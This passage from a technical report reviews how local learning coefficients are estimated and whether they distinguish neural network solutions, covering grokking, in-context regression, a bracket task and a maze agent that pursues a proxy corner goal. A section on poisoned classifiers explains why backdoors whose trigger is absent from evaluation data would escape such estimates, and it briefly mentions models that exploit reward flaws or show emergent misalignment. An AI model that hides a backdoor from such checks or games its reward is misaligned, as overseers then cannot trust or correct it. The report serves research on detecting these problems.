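Cai's correction estimates the noise from repeated measurements at the same weights. The researcher evaluates each sampled setting of the weights on several independent batches. The true loss is the same each time, so any differences in the results are noise, and the researcher subtracts the noise variance they imply. In the test, this lowered the estimate to 0.58, against a correct value of 0.55 for the step size used. Cai proves that the corrected estimate is right on average for any given path of the sampler, provided the batches used for evaluation are independent of those that move the weights. The correction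 can't fix errors in the path itself, such as those caused by steps that are too large or gradient noise that pushes the weights too far.

The mean-loss estimator is less exposed, but noise in its reference loss doesn't average out if the reference comes from a single batch. When losses vary across examples with a standard deviation of 1, a reference batch of 128 adds an error to the estimate with a standard deviation of about 2.7 at nβ = 30 and 122 at nβ = 1,385. Measuring the reference on the full dataset avoids this error. Using the lowest recorded loss as the reference can be worse, since the lowest of many noisy readings is usually too low. In Cai's test on w², that choice gave an estimate of 11.0, compared with 0.53 when the reference was the exact minimum.

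In the MNIST networks, Cai evaluated each sampled setting of the weights on 512 batches of 64 images. Noise accounted for 55.1% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 1, 77.5% at epoch 40 and 59.2% at epoch 100. Correcting for this noise reversed the trend between epochs 40 and 100. The uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559, while the corrected estimate rose from 180 to 228. The same reversal occurred in all five networks. The uncorrected estimate fell because the noise shrank by more than the corrected estimate rose.

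### Dependence on the scale explored

The corrected estimates still depend on how far from the checkpoint the sampler explores, which nβ and γ control. This can even reverse the order of two solutions. Suppose two solutions of a model with three weights have the excess losses

A: 0.01·(x² + y² + z²)

B: x² + y²

The true coefficients are 1.5 for A and 1 for B. At γ = 1 and nβ = 30, the estimates are 0.56 for A and 0.98 for B, because the pull towards w\* hides most of A's shallow curvature. Longer chains wouldn't correct this error, since a perfect sampler would return the same values. At nβ = 3,000, the estimates are 1.48 and 1.00, which rank A and B correctly.

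Cai repeated the MNIST estimates with four localisation radii, each double the one before. Doubling the radius is equivalent to dividing γ by four. The radii are relative to a standard choice that depends on the size of the network's weights. The table gives the corrected variance estimates, averaged over the five networks.

| Relative radius | Epoch 1 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,170 | 65 | 70 |
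| 1 | 1,385 | 180 | 228 |
| 2 | 1,485 | 463 | 564 |
| 4 | 1,246 | 840 | 894 |

At epoch 40, the estimates for the same weights ranged from 65 to 840. The direction in which they changed over time was much more consistent. The estimate fell between epochs 1 and 40 in all 20 combinations of five networks and four radii, and rose again by epoch 100 in 19 of them.

However, this late rise may not reflect an increase in λ. When Cai removed the part of the sampled losses that a linear slope would explain, the rise remained in only 3 of the 20 cases. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic at a stated scale and doesn't claim that it estimates λ at these checkpoints. The experiment is also small, covering one network design on one simple dataset, and the preprint includes no replication by another group. The 77.5% figure depends on the batch size, the number of evaluations and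 the radius, and it ranged from 62.5% to 88.2% in Cai's own tests of these settings.

### Which comparisons are defensible

The safest comparison is between two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data with the same loss, and sampled with identical settings. Both should be close to a minimum, and their loss traces should level off. The difference between the estimates should be clearly larger than the spread across chains and keep its sign when the researcher varies nβ and γ over a reasonable range. Otherwise the pair could resemble A and B above. Conclusions about two kinds of solution also require several training runs of each kind, because chains started from one network don't show how much networks vary.

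Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is reasonable under the same conditions, but the slope of the loss at each checkpoint needs to be checked separately. Researchers can report the length of the gradient alongside each estimate, or run both the mean-loss and variance estimators. A sudden change that appears with both estimators and at several scales is much stronger evidence of reorganisation than a gradual drift in one estimator.

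Comparing coefficients between architectures is hard to justify, even when the values are exact. Suppose linear networks with one, two and three layers all compute the same 5 × 5 matrix of rank 1. Aoyagi's formula gives the following coefficients for their most degenerate solutions.

| Layers | Weights | Lowest λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 75 | 10 |

The function is the same in each row, so the lower λ of the deeper networks does not reflect a difference in what they compute. If one maze agent had more layers than another, a difference between their coefficients could also be unrelated to their goals.

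Changing the units of the loss leaves λ unchanged but can alter the estimate. For example, doubling every reward affects the sampler the same way as doubling nβ, so estimates for agents with different reward scales are comparable only if the researcher adjusts nβ to compensate. For the same reason, an estimate made at nβ = 50 shouldn't be compared with one at nβ = 1,385.

Calculations that use the size of a difference need more accurate estimates than rankings do. In the earlier maze example, a difference of 203 between two LLC estimates gave a critical sample size of about 43,000 episodes. If the sampler had returned 70% of each true coefficient, the true difference would be 290 and the critical size about 64,000. The estimates would still rank the two policies correctly, but a prediction of when training should switch between them would be about 21,000 episodes too early.

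## Whether networks that generalise differently have different coefficients

Networks that fit the same training data but generalise differently often have different LLC estimates. The wanted solution, meaning the one that generalises as intended, usually, but not always, has the lower estimate. The evidence comes from supervised learning, in which every training example has a correct answer. Researchers chose tasks where they already knew the competing solutions. Several comparisons involve different data or architectures, so they are weaker evidence about λ.

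### Modular arithmetic

In modular addition, numbers wrap around at a fixed limit p, as the hours do on a clock. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers train a network on some of the p² possible sums and test it on the rest. The network can memorise the training sums or learn a rule that works for all of them. Networks often memorise first, then much later abruptly start to answer the test sums correctly. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*.

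A hackathon project in 2023 compared networks that had learned addition modulo p with networks of the same design trained on a random table of answers, which follows no rule and so had to be memorised. The LLC estimates for addition were close to 8p, about twice the theoretical minimum. For p up to 25, the estimates for the random table were close to a constant plus 0.8p², the number of memorised entries. At p = 25, these formulas give 200 for addition and 500 for the random table, leaving out the constant.

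The difference in growth makes sense, because a network that learns the rule can reuse what it represents about each of the p numbers, while one that memorises has to store an answer for every pair. The formulas imply that memorising would be simpler for very small tables. At p = 5, they give coefficients of 40 for the rule and 20 for memorising, but this is an extrapolation, since the project's smallest addition task had p = 23. The two groups of networks also trained on different data, so their estimates don't directly compare two solutions to the same problem.

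Researchers can make that comparison by following one network through grokking, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* does for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. The main experiment trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on 40% of the sums for p = 53, using 100 random seeds. The networks soon reached near-perfect accuracy on the training sums. Their average LLC estimate then rose to a peak and fell as accuracy on the other sums improved. The sampler used only the training sums, and accuracy on those hardly changed, so the estimate reflected something that training accuracy did not.

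It is less clear that λ itself fell. The researchers kept the sampler's settings fixed, but when they varied γ and the step size on a single trained network, the estimates changed by orders of magnitude. They also tracked the sum of the loss's second derivatives, an ordinary measure of curvature. It rose and fell with the LLC estimate until the networks generalised, then increased while the LLC estimate kept falling. A curvature measure would therefore have revealed the transition just as well, and the LLC estimate added separate information only after that.

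The paper also derives formulas for λ in these networks. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. Because the unit squares its input, multiplying its incoming weights by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a² leaves the function unchanged. That removes one direction per unit, so for a typical generalising solution with K hidden units,

λ = K(3p − 1)/2

provided K isn't too large. For the memorising solution, the derivation treats the incoming weights as frozen at their random starting values. Only the p outgoing weights of each unit can then vary, and λ is between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.

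With p = 53 and K = 1,024, the formula for the generalising solution gives 80,896, while the memorising range runs from about 2,800 to 27,136. The formulas therefore make the generalising solution more complex, contrary to the paper's account of grokking. This is mainly because the generalising formula lets the incoming weights vary and the memorising formula holds them fixed. If they could vary in both, a typical memorising network might have the same λ as a generalising one. The paper notes that a solution may use fewer distinct units than the network contains, which would lower its λ. To get below 27,136, the generalising network would have to use at most 343 of its 1,024 units. The experiments confirm that the final estimates grow roughly linearly with p and K, but the formulas don't establish which solution is simpler.

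The free energy formula also doesn't explain the delay before generalisation. If both solutions fit the training data equally well and the generalising one has the lower λ, Bayesian learning favours it at every sample size, yet a network can memorise first and stay at that solution for thousands of steps. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses λ to determine which solution Bayesian learning favours, and leaves the timing to be explained by the dynamics of gradient descent.

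Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the delay from the change in free energy. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, which relates the speed of a reaction to an energy barrier. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition with p = 53, and 168 of them grokked. For these, Lakkapragada estimated λ before and after the change and proposed that the time r between memorising and generalising follows

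r ∝ exp(b·ΔF)

where ΔF is the free energy before the change minus the free energy afterwards, and b is a positive constant. The logarithm of r fell as ΔF rose, though the relationship was weak. Lakkapragada counts this as support, but the formula as written predicts the opposite slope. The Arrhenius law also depends on the height of the barrier between two states, which the difference between their energies doesn't determine. A second experiment, on small networks that compress several features into fewer dimensions, was inconclusive because the slope changed sign with the method used to detect transitions.

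Lakkapragada also tested the estimator on simpler models. For linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a middle layer of width r, λ is r(200 − r)/2. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but at r = 50 it gave 3,295, about 12% below the true value of 3,750. For polynomials fitted on an interval, the estimates were below half the number of coefficients, and narrower intervals gave lower estimates. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes different polynomials equivalent. However, two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval, so the true λ is the same for every interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of small numbers are almost zero (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth), so the loss barely depends on their coefficients, and the pull towards w\* stops the sampler from moving far enough in those directions to detect their effect.

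In a footnote, Lakkapragada mentions a case in which the memorising network had the lower estimate because it had so much redundancy. When fitted to a sine-like function, a wide ReLU network memorised the data, while a linear model built from sine and cosine waves generalised. The two models had different architectures, so this doesn't show that memorising was simpler for either of them.

### Linear regression from examples in the prompt

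A network can also learn the wanted solution first and then lose it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples. Each sequence contained 16 pairs, each with an input x of eight numbers and an output y. Within a sequence, y was always the same weighted sum of the numbers in x, plus noise. The network had to predict each y from the earlier pairs. A set of eight weights is called a *task*, and the researchers varied M, the number of different tasks in the training data.

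The general solution is *ridge regression*. It estimates the task from the examples alone, with a mild preference for small values, and works equally well on new tasks. The specialised solution remembers the M training tasks. It averages them, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−S/(2σ²))

where S is the task's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.125.

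An example in which each task is a single slope shows how the specialised solution and ridge regression differ. Suppose the training tasks are y = x and y = −x, and the first example is x = 1, y = 0.5. The specialised solution estimates a slope of 0.999, because y = x fits the example far better than y = −x. Ridge regression estimates 0.5/(1 + 0.125) = 0.44. The specialised solution is nearly perfect if the sequence comes from y = x, but ridge regression is much closer if it comes from a new task with a slope of 0.4.

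Networks trained on 128 tasks or fewer ended up close to the specialised solution, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression, the general solution. Networks trained on 182 or 256 tasks finished in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the error on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. Comparing these networks' predictions throughout training confirmed that they approached the general solution before moving to the specialised one.

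Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula. The specialised solution always has lower loss on the training tasks than ridge regression, but the gap shrinks as M grows because a larger set of tasks better resembles the full range of possible tasks. They expected the λ of the specialised solution to grow with M, since it must encode more tasks. With few tasks, it should be simpler and more accurate than ridge regression, so training should go straight to it. With more tasks, it should be more accurate but more complex, so training should reach ridge regression first. With a great many tasks, its advantage in loss should be so small that it takes too long to affect training.

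The LLC estimate for the specialised solution started below that of ridge regression, rose with the number of tasks M, and overtook it at about the value of M where the detour through ridge regression began. More varied training data can therefore reverse which of the two kinds of solution is more complex.

The estimate for ridge regression came from networks trained on very many tasks, whereas the estimates for the specialised networks used their own, smaller sets of tasks. Because λ depends on the data distribution, the first estimate is only a stand-in for the λ of ridge regression on those smaller sets. The estimate for the specialised solution stopped rising once M exceeded 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the networks only partly learned that solution, in which case the estimates understate the full solution's complexity.

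The networks trained on 362 or more tasks are also a problem for the explanation. For any finite number of tasks, the free energy formula favours the specialised solution once there is enough data, yet these networks still behaved like ridge regression when training ended. Possible reasons include too little training, too small a network, or a difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. Grokking, where complexity falls, doesn't fit the explanation either. Carroll and colleagues say the theory could describe grokking only by including the smaller terms they left out of the formula.

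### Changing the data to favour one algorithm

If λ affects which solution a network learns, changing the λ of one solution should change how often networks learn it. *Patterning* tests this on a bracket task devised by Li and colleagues. A small transformer reads a sequence of up to 40 opening and closing brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested. For example, "(()())" is correct, but "())(" isn't, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match.

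Li and colleagues excluded from the training data every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but isn't correctly nested, such as "())(". Two rules therefore fit every training example. The *Nested* rule checks the nesting, and the *Equal-Count* rule only checks that the counts are equal. Nested rejects the excluded sequences and Equal-Count accepts them, so a network's accuracy on these sequences is near 1 if it learned Nested and near 0 if it learned Equal-Count.

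The researchers wanted to raise one rule's λ without raising the other's. They took three networks that had learned Nested and three that had learned Equal-Count. For each of 1,024 training sequences, they estimated the rate at which each network's complexity would change if that sequence became slightly more common. This rate is called the *susceptibility*. They then looked for sequences whose susceptibilities differed greatly between the two groups.

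Sequences predicted to make Nested more complex looked almost nested, such as "(())))", which would be correct without its last two brackets. In those predicted to make Equal-Count more complex, the numbers of opening and closing brackets typically differed by only two. The researchers generated more sequences of each type and replaced some of the incorrect sequences in the training data with them. Both rules reject all the added sequences, so neither gained an advantage in training accuracy.

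The first dataset, Almost Nested, had the intended effect. When the researchers re-estimated λ for 15 existing networks on the new data, it had risen substantially for those that used Nested and hardly at all for those that used Equal-Count. The second, Almost Equal, was meant to raise the λ of Equal-Count, but the estimates fell for all the networks, and most for those using Nested. This still gave Nested a relative advantage. *Patterning* suggests that the changes to the data may have been too large for susceptibilities, which describe the effect of very small changes.

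The researchers then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten starting points and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Relative change in λ̂ | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Against Nested | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | In favour of Nested | 0.497 |

With Almost Nested, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. With Almost Equal, more networks learned Nested than before, but many still didn't. Nested was thus much easier to eliminate than to promote. *Patterning* attributes this to how rare the added sequences are. In 100,000 random sequences, about 500 are almost nested by the researchers' definition and about 3,700 are almost equal, so adding almost nested sequences changes the data more.

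Both changes went in the direction the theory predicts, which makes this the strongest of the studies on whether λ influences what networks learn. But changing the data also altered the gradients throughout training. Almost-nested sequences may penalise half-learned versions of the Nested rule and so steer networks away from it early on, which could produce the same results even if λ played no part.

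The original results are also a poor quantitative fit to the free energy formula. If we treat the mean accuracy of 0.310 as 31 Nested networks out of 100, the odds are 69 to 31 in favour of Equal-Count. With 200,000 training examples and equal losses, a Bayesian learner would produce those odds if the two coefficients differed by about 0.07. A difference of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1. Unless the coefficients are almost equal, the mixture must depend on something else, such as the starting weights.

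The sampler's settings are another limitation. The researchers used nβ = 100 and a pull of γ = 500, much stronger than the 1 to 10 that Lau and colleagues recommend for difficult cases. At these settings, a direction with excess loss 2.5w² contributes half of its true value to the estimate, and shallower directions contribute less. The estimates therefore mostly reflect the steep directions of the two solutions. In their discussion, the researchers also concentrate on how the estimates changed and don't say which rule was simpler on the original data.

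### Local volume and poisoned networks

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure volume directly instead of how fast it shrinks. They define a region around a trained network's weights in which the network behaves almost the same. A setting of the weights belongs to this region if a chosen measure stays below a cutoff at every point on the straight line from the trained weights to that setting. They mainly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new predictions are from the trained network's. The *local volume* is the probability that weights drawn at random from the network's initialisation distribution fall in this region.

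For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate this probability at one in 10^(360 million), using a cutoff of 0.01. The negative logarithm of the probability is a number of bits, so a smaller volume means the network contains more information and is more complex.

λ is only the exponent in the volume law, V ≈ c·ε^λ, whereas local volume is V itself at a chosen tolerance, so it also depends on the constant c. In Scherlis and Belrose's experiments, the volume at small cutoffs grew roughly in proportion to ε^(d/2), as in a regular model with d weights. Any two networks of the same size would then have the same exponent, and only c could make their volumes differ.

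Estimating local volume doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum of the loss, because the trained network's divergence from itself is always zero. This avoids the problem with unfinished checkpoints. The estimate also doesn't require a long sampling chain. Scherlis and Belrose choose random directions, search along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, and average r^d. To get a plain volume, they multiply this average by a known constant. To get the probability, they weight each point along the line by its density under the initialisation distribution.

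The average is hard to estimate because a few directions dominate it. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^14,700 times as much. A typical sample misses the directions in which r is longest, so the estimate is almost always too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using gradient information that the Adam optimiser already stores. They still don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

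They applied the method to two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. One was trained normally. The other was *poisoned*, meaning that an extra term in its loss rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both did well on the training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse. At the end of training, it also had the smaller local volume, even when measured on clean training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

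For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose think the extra term slowed its learning at first, so it contained less information. Its volume dropped below that of the normal network only after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on ordinary validation images and the loss on the poison images diverged sharply. Comparing volumes earlier would have misidentified the normal network as the poisoned one. Local volume also shrank as Pythia 31M learned, so a small volume can mean either that a network has learned a lot or that it has learned something unwanted. The researchers needed a normal network for comparison to distinguish the two.

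Scherlis and Belrose hope that such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. Their poisoned network doesn't test this because it had no trigger. A backdoor may also be harder to detect with λ. If the trigger never appears in the data used for the estimate, weights that serve only the backdoor don't affect the loss and so add nothing to the estimate.

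None of these studies estimated λ for language models fine-tuned to misbehave, such as models with backdoors, models that exploit flaws in their reward, and models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers may have made such measurements, but no one has yet searched for them for this report.

### Whether the wanted solution is simpler

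The table lists the simpler solution in each case, meaning the one with the lower λ or, in the last two rows, the larger local volume.

| Comparison | Wanted solution | Alternative | Simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic, 2023 hackathon | Addition rule | Memorised random table | Wanted (different data) |
| Modular addition, estimates in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | Addition rule | Memorised sums | Wanted |
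| Modular addition, formulas in the same paper | Addition rule | Memorised sums | Alternative, but the formulas count different weights |
| Sine-like function, Lakkapragada | Sine and cosine model | Memorising ReLU network | Alternative (different architectures) |
| Linear regression with few tasks, Carroll and colleagues | Ridge regression | Remembered tasks | Alternative |
| Linear regression with more tasks, Carroll and colleagues | Ridge regression | Remembered tasks | Wanted |
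| Brackets, original data, *Patterning* | Nested | Equal-Count | Not stated |
| Poisoned classifier, early training, Scherlis and Belrose | Normal network | Poisoned network | Alternative |
| Poisoned classifier, end of training, Scherlis and Belrose | Normal network | Poisoned network | Wanted |

The wanted solution is only sometimes the simpler one. In the arithmetic and regression tasks, it tends to be simpler when the alternative has to memorise a lot. A general rule has roughly fixed complexity for a given kind of problem, whereas a memorising solution becomes more complex as the number of separate facts grows. Ridge regression is therefore simpler than memorising many tasks but more complex than memorising a few.

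This pattern doesn't carry over easily to proxy goals. Equal-Count is also a general rule rather than a memorised list of answers, and it requires less than Nested, since a correctly nested sequence must also have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A goal such as "go to the upper right corner" requires an agent to remember only one location, so it resembles regression with few tasks more than a large table of sums.

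## A maze agent with a known proxy goal

Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC of agents that learn to go to the corner of a maze before they learn to go to the cheese. The corner is a proxy goal because the cheese is often there during training. An agent's behaviour shows which goal it is pursuing, so the researchers can check whether the estimates change when the goal does.

### From loss to regret

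For the maze agent, regret takes the place of the loss. Let V\*(s) be the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from the starting state s. An episode τ that starts in s and earns the return r(τ) has the regret

g(τ) = V\*(s) − r(τ)

If the network can represent an optimal policy, the regret G(w) of a policy with weights w is the average of g over the episodes it produces. In the maze, an agent that reaches the cheese earns a reward of 1, multiplied by the discount rate for every step after the first. At a discount rate of 0.98, an agent that takes 10 steps earns 0.83, and one that takes 20 steps earns 0.68. If the shortest route takes 10 steps, the slower agent has a regret of 0.15 for that episode, and an agent that never reaches the cheese has a regret of 0.83.

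To estimate a policy's regret from episodes that other policies produced, Elliott and colleagues reweight each episode. If the policy with weights wᵢ produced episode τᵢ, the estimated regret of w is

Gₙ(w) = (1/n)·Σ [q_w(τᵢ)/q_wᵢ(τᵢ)]·g(τᵢ)

where q_w(τ) is the probability of the episode under w. The maze affects both probabilities equally and cancels out, leaving a ratio of action probabilities. For example, suppose the old policy chose each of ten moves with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose them with probability 0.9. The episode then counts 1.8¹⁰ ≈ 357 times. The estimate is right on average, but it can be very noisy when the two policies differ a lot.

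### The condition at suboptimal plateaus

The free energy formula carries over to regret under two main conditions. The first, that no episode has negative regret, holds in the maze because every move has its intended effect. It would fail in a lottery where the best policy wins a reward of 1 in half of the episodes and 0 otherwise, because V\* would be 0.5 and a winning episode would have a regret of −0.5.

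The second condition applies to each local minimum w₀ of the regret. For all weights w near w₀, and any weights w′ that may have produced the data, there must be a constant C such that

E[((q_w(τ) − q_w₀(τ))·g(τ)/q_w′(τ))²] ≤ C·(G(w) − G(w₀))

The left side measures how much each episode's contribution to the estimated regret differs between w and w₀. The right side is proportional to the true difference in regret. The condition therefore requires that if two policies have nearly equal regret, each episode contributes nearly equally to their estimates. Globally optimal policies meet this condition, but it has not been verified for the plateaus where the agents pursue the corner.

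There is some reason to doubt that the condition holds in the maze. Suppose an agent always goes to the top left corner and starts to the left of the cheese. It misses the cheese whether it goes up first or left first, so changing the order leaves its regret the same but changes which episodes are likely. The right side of the inequality is then zero and the left side is positive. If a small change to the weights can alter the order, the condition fails. The random error in n·Gₙ could then grow in proportion to √n, which eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. If it did, the coefficient would no longer determine which policy the learner prefers.

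A plateau may also not be a local minimum. Before the agents learn to go to the corner, they move up or left at random. Such an agent would earn more if it went up slightly more often when the cheese was directly above it. If a small change to the weights can achieve this, the usual definition of λ doesn't apply. The maze agent also uses ReLU units, so it isn't analytic, as the theorem requires. For the early phases, the theory can therefore only suggest predictions to test, and Elliott and colleagues use it this way. They predict that regret drops suddenly between plateaus and that the LLC rises at each drop.

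### The maze and its phases

The maze is an open 11 × 11 grid inside a wall, with a mouse and a piece of cheese in different cells. It is a simplified version of a maze from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025). The cheese is in a uniformly random cell in a fraction α of episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The mouse always starts in a random cell.

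The policy is a convolutional network, which scans the grid with small filters and returns a probability for each of the four moves. It has 15 convolutional layers and about 197,000 weights, counted layer by layer. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, an algorithm that plays a batch of episodes and makes each move more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. A training run has about 8,100 updates with 9,600 episodes each, or 78 million episodes in total. There are only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could calculate the regret exactly.

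Training typically goes through three phases.

1. The agent moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. The agent goes to the top left corner by a shortest path, and passes through the cheese if it is on the way.
3. The agent goes directly to the cheese.

In a variant of phase 2, the agent ignores the cheese even when it could collect it on the way. To identify phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues treat an agent's move probabilities in all 14,520 states as a single point. They assign the agent to a phase when the distance from this point to that phase's ideal policies is at most 15% of the maximum possible distance.

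They trained 14 or 15 agents for each of twelve combinations of α (0.4 to 0.7) and the discount rate (0.97 to 0.99). All agents entered phase 1 early. The number of updates before they entered phase 2 closely followed the formula

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − discount rate)

which gives about 990 updates for α = 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.98. A higher discount rate prolongs phase 1, as one would expect, because it makes a slow route less costly. The effect of α is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues reason that a larger α gives agents more incentive to leave phase 1, yet in the fitted formula it delays phase 2. At the highest discount rate, agents with α = 0.6 or 0.7 skipped phase 2 and went straight to the cheese.

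### LLC estimates in each phase

For the main LLC experiment, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 agents with α = 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.98, the combination at which the largest proportion of runs went through both transitions. They estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each phase. The table gives the means and standard deviations of these estimates. The returns and regrets were calculated for this report, using ideal versions of the three policies.

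| Phase | Behaviour | Return | Regret | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up or left at random | 0.35 | 0.51 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | To the corner, via the cheese if possible | 0.49 | 0.37 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | To the cheese | 0.86 | 0 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Both predictions held. Regret fell abruptly between plateaus, and the estimates rose abruptly at the same times. Elliott and colleagues call this pattern opposing staircases. The policy that pursues the proxy goal also has the lower estimate, as proponents of the theory would expect.

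The estimates from different phases overlap only a little. If they are normally distributed within each phase, a random estimate from phase 2 exceeds a random one from phase 3 about 2% of the time, and the figure for phases 1 and 2 is about the same. Sorting individual agents is slightly harder, since a cutoff at 198 would misclassify about 6% of the agents from each of phases 2 and 3. This cutoff would apply only to agents with the same architecture, training distribution and sampler settings.

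In this experiment, however, nobody needs λ̂ to tell the phases apart, because their regrets are 0.51, 0.37 and 0, and a few test episodes with the cheese away from the corner would reveal the goal. The estimates are also slow to compute. Estimating λ̂ for each checkpoint took about 5 hours on a graphics processor, while an entire training run took about 3 hours on a somewhat older processor. At that rate, the 450 checkpoints in the table took about 2,250 hours.

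The estimates also change when the goal stays the same. In every run, λ̂ drifted down during phase 3 while the policy and its regret stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This is possible in principle, since two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different coefficients, as in the deep linear networks.

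The drift could also come from the agent becoming more decisive. A network turns scores for the possible moves into probabilities. With two possible moves, the better one has a probability of 88% if its score leads by 2, and 99.8% if it leads by 6. If the sampler's noise reduces the lead by 1, the probability falls by 15 percentage points in the first case and by 0.4 points in the second. An agent with larger leads would therefore lose less return during sampling and have a lower λ̂, even if it had not found a simpler representation. Either way, a fall in λ̂ is not evidence that an agent has changed its goal.

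### How much return the sampler destroys

The sampler's settings affect what these estimates mean. Elliott and colleagues ran five chains of 6,000 steps at nβ = 1,000, with a localisation strength of γ = 200. Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in regret, that rise was 0.03 in phase 1, 0.13 in phase 2 and 0.33 in phase 3. The phase 3 rise is nearly as large as the difference in regret between an ideal cheese-seeking policy and an ideal corner-seeking one. The phase 3 estimate therefore describes a wide neighbourhood of weights, in which the average policy earns little more than a corner-seeking agent.

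Regret also has an upper limit, unlike the loss in most supervised learning. An agent's return can't fall below zero, so its regret can rise by at most its current return. At nβ = 1,000, this limits λ̂ to about 350 in phase 1, 490 in phase 2 and 860 in phase 3. Part of the increase in λ̂ between phases could therefore arise because better agents have more return to lose. This can't explain the whole increase, because the share of return lost during sampling also rose, from 8% in phase 1 to 26% in phase 2 and 38% in phase 3. But the size of the increases is less reliable than their direction.

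The strong pull towards w\* makes the estimates undercount shallow directions. At these settings, a direction with excess regret 0.1w² contributes half of its true value, and flatter ones contribute less. A slope in the regret would lower the estimates further. Cai's formula for a linear loss gives a reduction of (nβ)²/γ times the squared length of the gradient, and (nβ)²/γ is 5,000 here. A gradient of length 0.05 would therefore lower λ̂ by 12.5, which is 44% of the phase 1 mean of 28.4. Elliott and colleagues guarded against the worst cases by choosing settings that avoid chains that spend much of their time at lower regret than the starting weights.

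### Whether the free energy formula predicts the timing

With values for both regret and λ̂, we can check the formula's predictions about timing. The λ̂ estimates for phases 2 and 3 differ by 203 and the ideal regrets by 0.37, so the critical sample size is about 4,600 episodes, less than half of the first training batch. Yet the agent that Elliott and colleagues show in detail was still going to the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes.

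Errors in the estimates can't explain a discrepancy this large. For the formula to favour corner-seeking after 19 million episodes, the coefficients would have to differ by more than 400,000, but no coefficient of this network can exceed half its number of weights, or about 99,000. The long plateaus must therefore come mostly from the way gradient descent moves through the landscape. Elliott and colleagues count every episode seen so far as part of the dataset only to make a rough comparison between the two kinds of learning, and they don't claim to predict the timing.

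The formula may not predict a corner-seeking phase. If we use the mean estimates as coefficients, phases 1 and 3 have the same free energy at about 5,000 episodes, and phase 2 has a higher one. A Bayesian learner would then switch directly from random movement to cheese-seeking. But phase 2 would briefly have the lowest free energy if its mean estimate were 109 instead of 126. The ceiling on regret and the pull towards w\* could easily cause errors of that size.

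The formula predicts the effect of α better. If the coefficients stay fixed, phase 2 does have the lowest free energy for a while at α = 0.3, because missing the cheese outside the corner then loses less reward on average. With a larger α, the learner is more likely to skip the phase. Real agents showed the same tendency at discount rates of 0.98 and 0.99. But the coefficients also depend on α, so this is only a rough comparison.

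Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023 that each sudden transition in training has a counterpart in Bayesian learning, and Elliott and colleagues see a parallel in their own predictions. The simultaneous jumps in regret and λ̂ fit this idea, but they would also fit a more modest explanation, in which a better policy requires more precisely set weights and gradient descent finds those weights late for reasons unrelated to the posterior.

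### When the cheese is always in the corner

The most informative comparison would be at α = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner during training. Corner-seeking and cheese-seeking both have zero regret there, so only a second measure could distinguish them. Elliott and colleagues, citing Abdel Sadek and colleagues, report that an agent trained this way learns to seek only the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere. Their main results do not compare the LLCs of the two policies at α = 0. The difference of 203 can't replace that comparison, because it comes from α = 0.6, where 60% of the episodes penalise an agent for ignoring the cheese.

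A corner-seeking agent and a cheese-seeking agent could have the same local learning coefficient, λ. Suppose an agent has one weight u that moves it towards the corner and another weight v that moves it towards the cheese. When the cheese is in the corner, only their sum matters, so let the excess regret be (u + v − 1)². The corner-seeking agent has u = 1 and v = 0, and the cheese-seeking agent has u = 0 and v = 1. Both lie on the line u + v = 1, where the excess regret is zero and λ is 1/2 everywhere. Even a well-tuned sampler would return the same estimate for both.

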